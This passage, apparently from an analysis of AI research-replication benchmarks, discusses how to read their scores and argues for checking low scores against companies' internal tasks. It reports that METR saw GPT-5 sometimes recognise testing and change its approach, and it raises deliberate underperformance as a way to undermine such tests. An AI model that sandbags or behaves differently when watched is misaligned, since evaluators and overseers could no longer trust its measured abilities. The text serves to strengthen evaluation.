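A low score is also reassuring only if it reflects the model's full ability. OpenAI describes its results for GPT-5.4 Thinking as a lower bound, because longer runs, more training or a different scaffold might raise the scores. A model could also do badly on purpose. When METR tested GPT-5, it found that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested and changed its approach. A monitor found no clear evidence of deliberate underperformance in 789 runs, but METR thinks that a sufficiently capable model could undermine such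 tests.

Agents can speed up or interfere with research inside a company before the public gets the model. OpenAI reports METR's comment that, if METR had found serious risks of this kind in GPT-5, the best time to act would have passed before METR got access. A replication score meant to inform decisions about internal use therefore has to be available before that use starts, perhaps from an earlier version of the model.

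The threshold may also be the wrong one. METR objects that Anthropic, in its argument about automated research, overlooks the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. Replication scores are better evidence about acceleration than about full automation, because an agent that only builds and runs experiments can't replace a researcher but could let each researcher try many more ideas.

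For now, a high replication score is best treated as a reason to run more expensive tests on company work. A low score isn't a good reason to skip those tests unless the company has checked that models with low scores also do badly on its own tasks. To check this, the company would run the same models on the replication tasks and its own tasks, with similar effort and time, and publish how well the scores agree.

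Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own employees. These evaluators could compare the two sets of scores and publish the correlation without revealing the company's tasks.
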